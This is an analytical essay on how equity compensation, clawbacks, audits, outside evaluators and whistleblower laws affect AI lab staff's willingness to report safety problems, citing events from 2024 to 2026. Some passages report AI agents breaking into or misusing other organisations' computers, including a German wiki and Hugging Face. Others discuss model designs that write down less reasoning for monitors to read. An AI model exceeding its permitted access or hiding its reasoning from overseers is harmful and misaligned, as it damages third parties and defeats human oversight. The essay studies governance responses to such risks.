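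The same financial interest gives the engineer a reason to oppose a pause in development, even though a pause involves no misconduct. A pause that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost the engineer $500,000 on the vested shares and $300,000 on the unvested ones. An engineer paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing as long as the job continued.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online post, argues that fear of losing staff could stop a company from pausing. A pause would leave many of the people who train new models with little to do. They might then join rivals that had not paused and take their knowledge with them, so the company would lose its lead and the pause would achieve less. The post cites events at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave together for a competitor, and Altman returned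 within days. The post recommends early warning of a pause, other projects for the staff affected and paid leave.

One reader replied that companies should pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggested that companies buy back shares from staff. A third thought the problem was smaller than it looked, since software companies often move people between very different teams and most researchers could find safety work. The writer of the post admits knowing almost nothing about how developers govern themselves. The post and replies offer arguments but no evidence that equity has ever stopped a pause.

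Anthropic's filing gives shareholders a reason to worry about one company pausing alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the filing as a plan that depends on AI systems helping to build better ones, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. On his reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Its employees should lose less from a joint pause than from a solo one, because no rival could overtake the company in the meantime.

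He also describes a special class of shares that gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have pledged most of their shares gain less personally when the price rises, but they may still want it to rise because the charities would receive more.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. This went further than ordinary forfeiture, which applies only to unvested equity.

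Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million (*OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, as published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser). That was the vast majority of what he owned, and he was prepared to lose all of it. He had left because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

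People who have resigned have no salary to lose and should be freer to speak than current employees. OpenAI's exit terms took away much of that freedom. If Kokotajlo had thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI would enforce them, his expected loss from criticising the company would still have been $170,000.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it had never taken vested equity from a former employee and never would. Altman said he had been unaware of the terms and was "genuinely embarrassed". The company promised to drop the clause for employees who left in future and to release those who had already signed. Even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, they could still have kept people quiet, because departing staff could not know that it never would, though nobody can measure how much criticism the terms prevented.

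In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others published an open letter, known as "A Right to Warn". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, counts seven former and four current OpenAI employees among the signatories, along with one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Several of the current OpenAI staff signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

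- make and enforce no agreements that forbid criticism of the company
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- refrain from retaliation against employees who go public after other channels have failed

OpenAI answered that employees could already raise concerns, including through an anonymous hotline. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group without charge, pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect reports of illegal activity. An employee who warned the public about a dangerous but lawful practice might have had no protection.

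Withdrawing the terms removed the threat to vested shares, but current staff still lose their unvested shares if the company dismisses them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believes he was dismissed for his safety warnings, and that OpenAI denies this.

### Leaving before the shares vest

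Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there, and accused both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees needed six months' service before any shares vested, so Coxon left with none. He said this meant he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology.

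Jacob Coxon had less to lose than many colleagues because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had built up a smaller stake than people who had been there for years, and he still owned equity in OpenAI. Neither he nor Anthropic has said publicly what the lost shares would have been worth, which makes it hard to judge how much he gave up. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he said the money had hardly affected his decision. If that is right, a larger grant would not have kept him either, and the reporting condition fits him only if he placed a very high value on speaking up.

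Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His resignation was a warning that pressure to race might lead companies to cut corners or skip steps in their oversight in the future.

One resignation cannot show how equity affects the rest of the staff, because anyone who shared Coxon's worries but stayed for the shares would have gone unnoticed. Mills notes that researchers who had earlier left other companies over safety, particularly Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. A better test would compare the dates of many resignations with vesting dates. If unvested shares keep worried employees in their jobs, departures over safety should be less common just before a large vesting date than just after it.

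Some employees with a lot to lose spoke up without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent. Presumably neither expected to be dismissed for saying so. An engineer who publicly identified a manager and a test that had been skipped might be less confident of keeping their job.

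## Deterring unsafe shortcuts and concealment at AI developers

Fear of dismissal deters an engineer from skipping a safety test only if the employer would dismiss someone for skipping it. An AI developer trying to meet a release date might not, because its managers may want the test skipped. An engineer who insists on running the test may instead be the one who risks dismissal.

### Four kinds of conduct

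An engineer may take a shortcut for personal gain, for example by skipping a test to save a week's work. A manager may want the shortcut to meet a release date. An employee may make an honest mistake, such as leaving a monitoring system switched off, and then hide it. Or the company may withhold information about an incident that its staff reported properly.

The table uses invented probabilities to compare these for an employee with a lot to lose. The safer course means running the test, refusing the manager's request, reporting the mistake or telling people outside the company.

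| Conduct | Chance of dismissal for it | Chance of dismissal for the safer course | Average gain from the safer course, $1 million at stake | Average gain from the safer course, $2 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for personal gain | 0.05 | 0 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Shortcut that managers want | 0.05 | 0.10 | −$50,000 | −$100,000 |
| Honest mistake kept hidden | 0.05 | 0.20 | −$150,000 | −$300,000 |
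| Company decision to withhold information | 0 | 0.50 | −$500,000 | −$1,000,000 |

A more valuable job improves conduct only in the top row, where it deters shortcuts that save the engineer less than $50,000 or $100,000 worth of time. In the other rows, the employee is more likely to lose the job by taking the safer course, so higher pay makes conduct worse, as it would have for Wells Fargo's branch staff. Different probabilities could reverse these results. If a developer dismissed managers who asked for shortcuts and never punished anyone for refusing, high pay would also discourage the shortcuts that managers want.

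Some evidence suggests that managers at AI developers put schedules first. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, those employees neither took the shortcut nor hid it, so giving them more to lose could not have improved their conduct.

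It is harder to tell how developers treat engineers who skip tests for their own convenience, because a company can dismiss someone for that without announcing it. In its best-known dismissals of researchers, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. These cases show that OpenAI punishes suspected leaks, but not whether it punishes unsafe shortcuts.

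### When the company keeps quiet

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into or misused computers belonging to other organisations. One group of agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew about this for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers revealed it. Around the end of September the company said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to such activity. One case involved the Australian government, which OpenAI's agents had targeted once before. OpenAI conceded that it needed clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

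Whether a delay like this involves misconduct by staff depends on who knew about the incident and when. An engineer who deleted the logs or told nobody concealed the incident from the company. But if the engineer reported it the same day and executives then waited three months to tell the victim, no employee broke a company rule. The engineer could have warned the victim directly, but the company might have treated that as a leak, which would have given a well-paid engineer a strong reason to stay silent.

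The penalty for withholding information therefore has to fall on the company or on the executives who decide to withhold it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his office counted at least 80 cyber incidents and accused the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that its effort to understand the incidents had been extensive and transparent, and that every major developer faced the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

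Fines may be too small to deter AI developers from unsafe shortcuts. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). That is less than the average stock pay of one OpenAI employee in 2025. If postponing a release would cost a company $50 million, a $1 million fine would not stop it from breaking its framework, even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost it far more than the fine.

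### Rules precise enough to enforce

An employer can't easily punish people for breaking a vague rule. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. If a rule only requires the company to consider a pause, a manager who decides against one hasn't broken it.

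Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. Some of the scoring was subjective, and developers may have improved their frameworks since.

Developers could make their rules easier to enforce by keeping a permanent record of each safety decision. The record would list the required test and its result. If someone approved a release without the test, it would also include that person's name and any objections. There would then be a gap in the record if an engineer skipped a test without approval, and a manager who wanted a test skipped would have to sign for the decision.

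Suppose a manager would receive a $100,000 bonus for releasing a model on time and would lose $4 million if dismissed. If the chance of being blamed for skipping a test is 1%, the average loss is $40,000, so the shortcut is worthwhile. A signed record that raises the chance to 5% would increase the average loss to $200,000, which is more than the bonus. This assumes that senior executives would punish the manager. If they also wanted the early release, the record would be useful mainly to outsiders with a right to read it.

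Keeping records can also lead people to write less down. A manager might ask for a shortcut over lunch, and an engineer might keep doubts out of an official form that lawyers could later demand. It would help to block a model's release until someone has signed for each required test.

### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that such reviews are likely to improve compliance. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and point out that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. A company with a weak framework could still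 pass, because the review doesn't judge whether the framework is adequate.

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | Documents such as organisation charts | Also internal reports and interviews with staff | Also technical material such as code and monitoring systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
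| What happens if the company falls short | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | As the need arises | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would hardly deter anyone from skipping a test, because reviewers cannot tell from an organisation chart which tests took place. A comprehensive review could make detection much more likely. If reviewers check 20 of 200 required safety steps and recognise half of the breaches among them, each skipped step has an extra 5 per cent chance of being detected. Where the chance was already 5 per cent, it rises to almost 10 per cent. With $1 million at stake, the largest gain deterred rises from $50,000 to about $98,000.

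Yearly reviews may come too late to prevent harm, since a company could release several models between reviews. A review before each major release would find a skipped test while there was still time to run it. It would also cost more and could delay the release, which gives managers a reason to want a quick, shallow review.

Reviewers can leak or misuse what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and limiting their access to what the task requires. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. A review that relies on interviews will miss a shortcut if everyone who knows about it is afraid of the manager who ordered it.

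### Outside evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company for months can see more than a yearly reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, describes how Anthropic then agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. OpenAI tried out a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit.

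These evaluators can lose access, though they do not lose shares or a salary if they delay a release. If METR published a finding that embarrassed a developer, the developer could decline to renew the agreement. Auditors who expose a client's fraud run the same risk. An evaluator that wants to continue its work may therefore soften a report, even if nobody asks it to.

The companies also control what evaluators can see and publish. According to Nolan, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days of access after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the later trial. Anthropic's agreement excludes the internal design of its models, which the company considers especially likely to leak. These limits protect valuable secrets, but some of the safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers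 raised in 2026 were about the internal design of models.

Government could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. In September 2026 California passed two laws that create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. An evaluator that would lose its certificate for hiding a danger has a reason to report it even if its client objects. The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month also provides for outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, but it is voluntary.

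### Paying evaluators in cash

Developers also employ risk evaluators, who test models and advise on whether a release is safe. Many receive much of their pay in shares, so, like other staff, they lose money if a delay lowers the share price. Some people propose paying evaluators entirely in cash to reduce this conflict of interest.

The main reply is that equity makes an evaluator's warning more credible, because colleagues know that the evaluator loses money by raising the alarm. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who is paid like everyone else more than one who seems to belong to a separate safety faction.

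The reply is right about the warnings evaluators give, but it omits the ones they do not give. Suppose a company develops 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous.

| | Evaluators paid in cash | Evaluators paid partly in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous models | 18 | 10 |
| Warnings about safe models | 16 | 2 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 53% | 83% |
| Dangerous models with no warning | 2 | 10 |

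If executives act on every warning, evaluators paid in cash stop 18 dangerous models and those paid in shares stop 10. But if executives act on only half of the warnings from evaluators paid in cash, those evaluators stop nine. In this example, cash is better if executives act on at least 56 per cent of those evaluators' warnings about dangerous models. Which kind of pay is better therefore depends on whether the main problem is that evaluators stay silent or that executives don't listen. The *New York Times* report suggests that executives not listening is a problem at OpenAI, but it does not show that they would have listened to people with more shares.

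A company could address that problem by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release. Evaluators would still have to judge ambiguous results, but they would not need to lose money for their warnings to be taken seriously. Cash therefore seems the better choice for people whose main job is to judge risk.

The cost would be manageable if only evaluators received cash instead of shares. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares with cash would cost $30 million a year for 50 evaluators, compared with $600 million for 1,000 technical staff. An engineer who became an evaluator would also have to sell any shares from the earlier job, which might discourage some good candidates. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since an evaluator could still fear losing a large salary, and the executives who decide on releases would still own shares.

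### Safe reporting or clawback for hidden mistakes

In the table of the four kinds of conduct, an employee with $1 million at stake gained $150,000 on average by hiding a mistake. An employer could cancel this gain by threatening to claw back vested shares from anyone who hides a mistake. If those shares are worth C, hiding a mistake costs the employee 0.05 × ($1 million + C) on average, and reporting it costs 0.20 × $1 million. The two costs are equal when C is $3 million.

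Promising not to dismiss anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake would work better, as in the earlier example of the nurse. If an engineer accidentally gives an agent internet access and reports it promptly, an AI developer could offer the kind of limited immunity that US pilots have, as long as it can check from automatic logs whether it really was an accident.

Clawback would still be useful for deliberate concealment that is discovered years later, after the employee has left or the shares have vested. It could also apply to executives who withhold information about an incident, though someone other than those executives would have to enforce it.

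Managers could also use a clawback clause against critics if they decided what counted as "concealment" or "breach of trust". Like OpenAI's former exit terms, such a clause could frighten critics. To prevent this, the contract would have to define concealment narrowly, exempt reports to regulators and leave the decision to an independent reviewer.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The risk that an employer will punish the wrong people became a public issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext.

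All three wanted people to remain able to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026 some people at AI companies discussed designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that the industry agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read, and Balesni discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive.

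On 1 September a news site reported that Astra, an OpenAI model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, of passing on the information, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, to talk to him. Greenblatt and the three researchers deny leaking anything confidential.

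| Researcher | Reason that the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with an outside group through unapproved channels | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and shared no company secrets |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

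OpenAI disputes parts of this. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI also said that all three had violated its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Its research leaders wrote in a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are generally private.

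Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and OpenAI did not dismiss all of its critics. thezvi records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also said that it agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations. But Korbak says that he received no details and nothing in writing, and OpenAI's public reasons are too general to check. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because of who they were.

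The effect on other employees depends on why they think OpenAI dismissed the three. If they think the reason was a leak, they have more reason to protect secrets but no new reason to hide a safety problem. Employees who think OpenAI was punishing safety work have more reason to stay silent, even inside the company. Those who are unsure have some reason to do both.

Suppose an employee with $1 million at stake is 70 per cent sure that OpenAI's account is true. Raising a safety concern carries a 2 per cent chance of dismissal if the account is true and a 30 per cent chance if the researchers are right. The employee's overall chance of dismissal is then 10.4 per cent, an expected loss of $104,000, compared with $20,000 for someone certain that OpenAI's account is true. Even an employee who mostly trusts the company may therefore keep quiet, and the effect is larger for colleagues with more unvested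 shares.

A loosely worded policy makes this worse. Employees can follow a rule that lets them discuss test results with METR but not the design of a model. But if they know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, their safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang says she fears that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for such conversations, which would also help OpenAI protect its secrets.

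Korbak has said that former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI's research leaders say that staff debate safety every day. Both have an interest in how the public sees the dismissals, and frightened employees are unlikely to come forward. The number of concerns that staff raise with outside evaluators would be better evidence if the evaluators were already counting them before October. Giving dismissed employees written reasons and letting an independent reviewer check those reasons would reassure the rest of the staff without revealing secrets.

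### Legal protection in December 2026

The three researchers probably had no legal protection for talking to outside safety groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the think tank LawAI, as saying that California law protects employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who tell private organisations or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not protect that second group, and he reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers might have a stronger claim if OpenAI had dismissed them for concerns they raised internally.

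SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. The protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test might not qualify.

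The law also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. OpenAI said in 2024 that it already had an anonymous hotline. But staff may doubt that any internal channel is anonymous if they have heard that security officers asked colleagues to unlock their phones, even if the officers were looking for something else.

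An employee also has to show why the employer acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 makes this easier for the employees it covers, because once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

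The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, and an employer that dismisses someone after a report must prove that the report was not the reason. The law protects people who go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. It operates through the national laws of member states, so it offers less protection to researchers in California.

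The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It would therefore protect staff who report some dangers that break no law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

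Better protection for employees makes it riskier for a company to withhold information, but the company can still do so if nobody comes forward. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, began rewriting it to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas the original would have replaced state laws such as California's. Both parties support rules for the most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing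 of any law uncertain.
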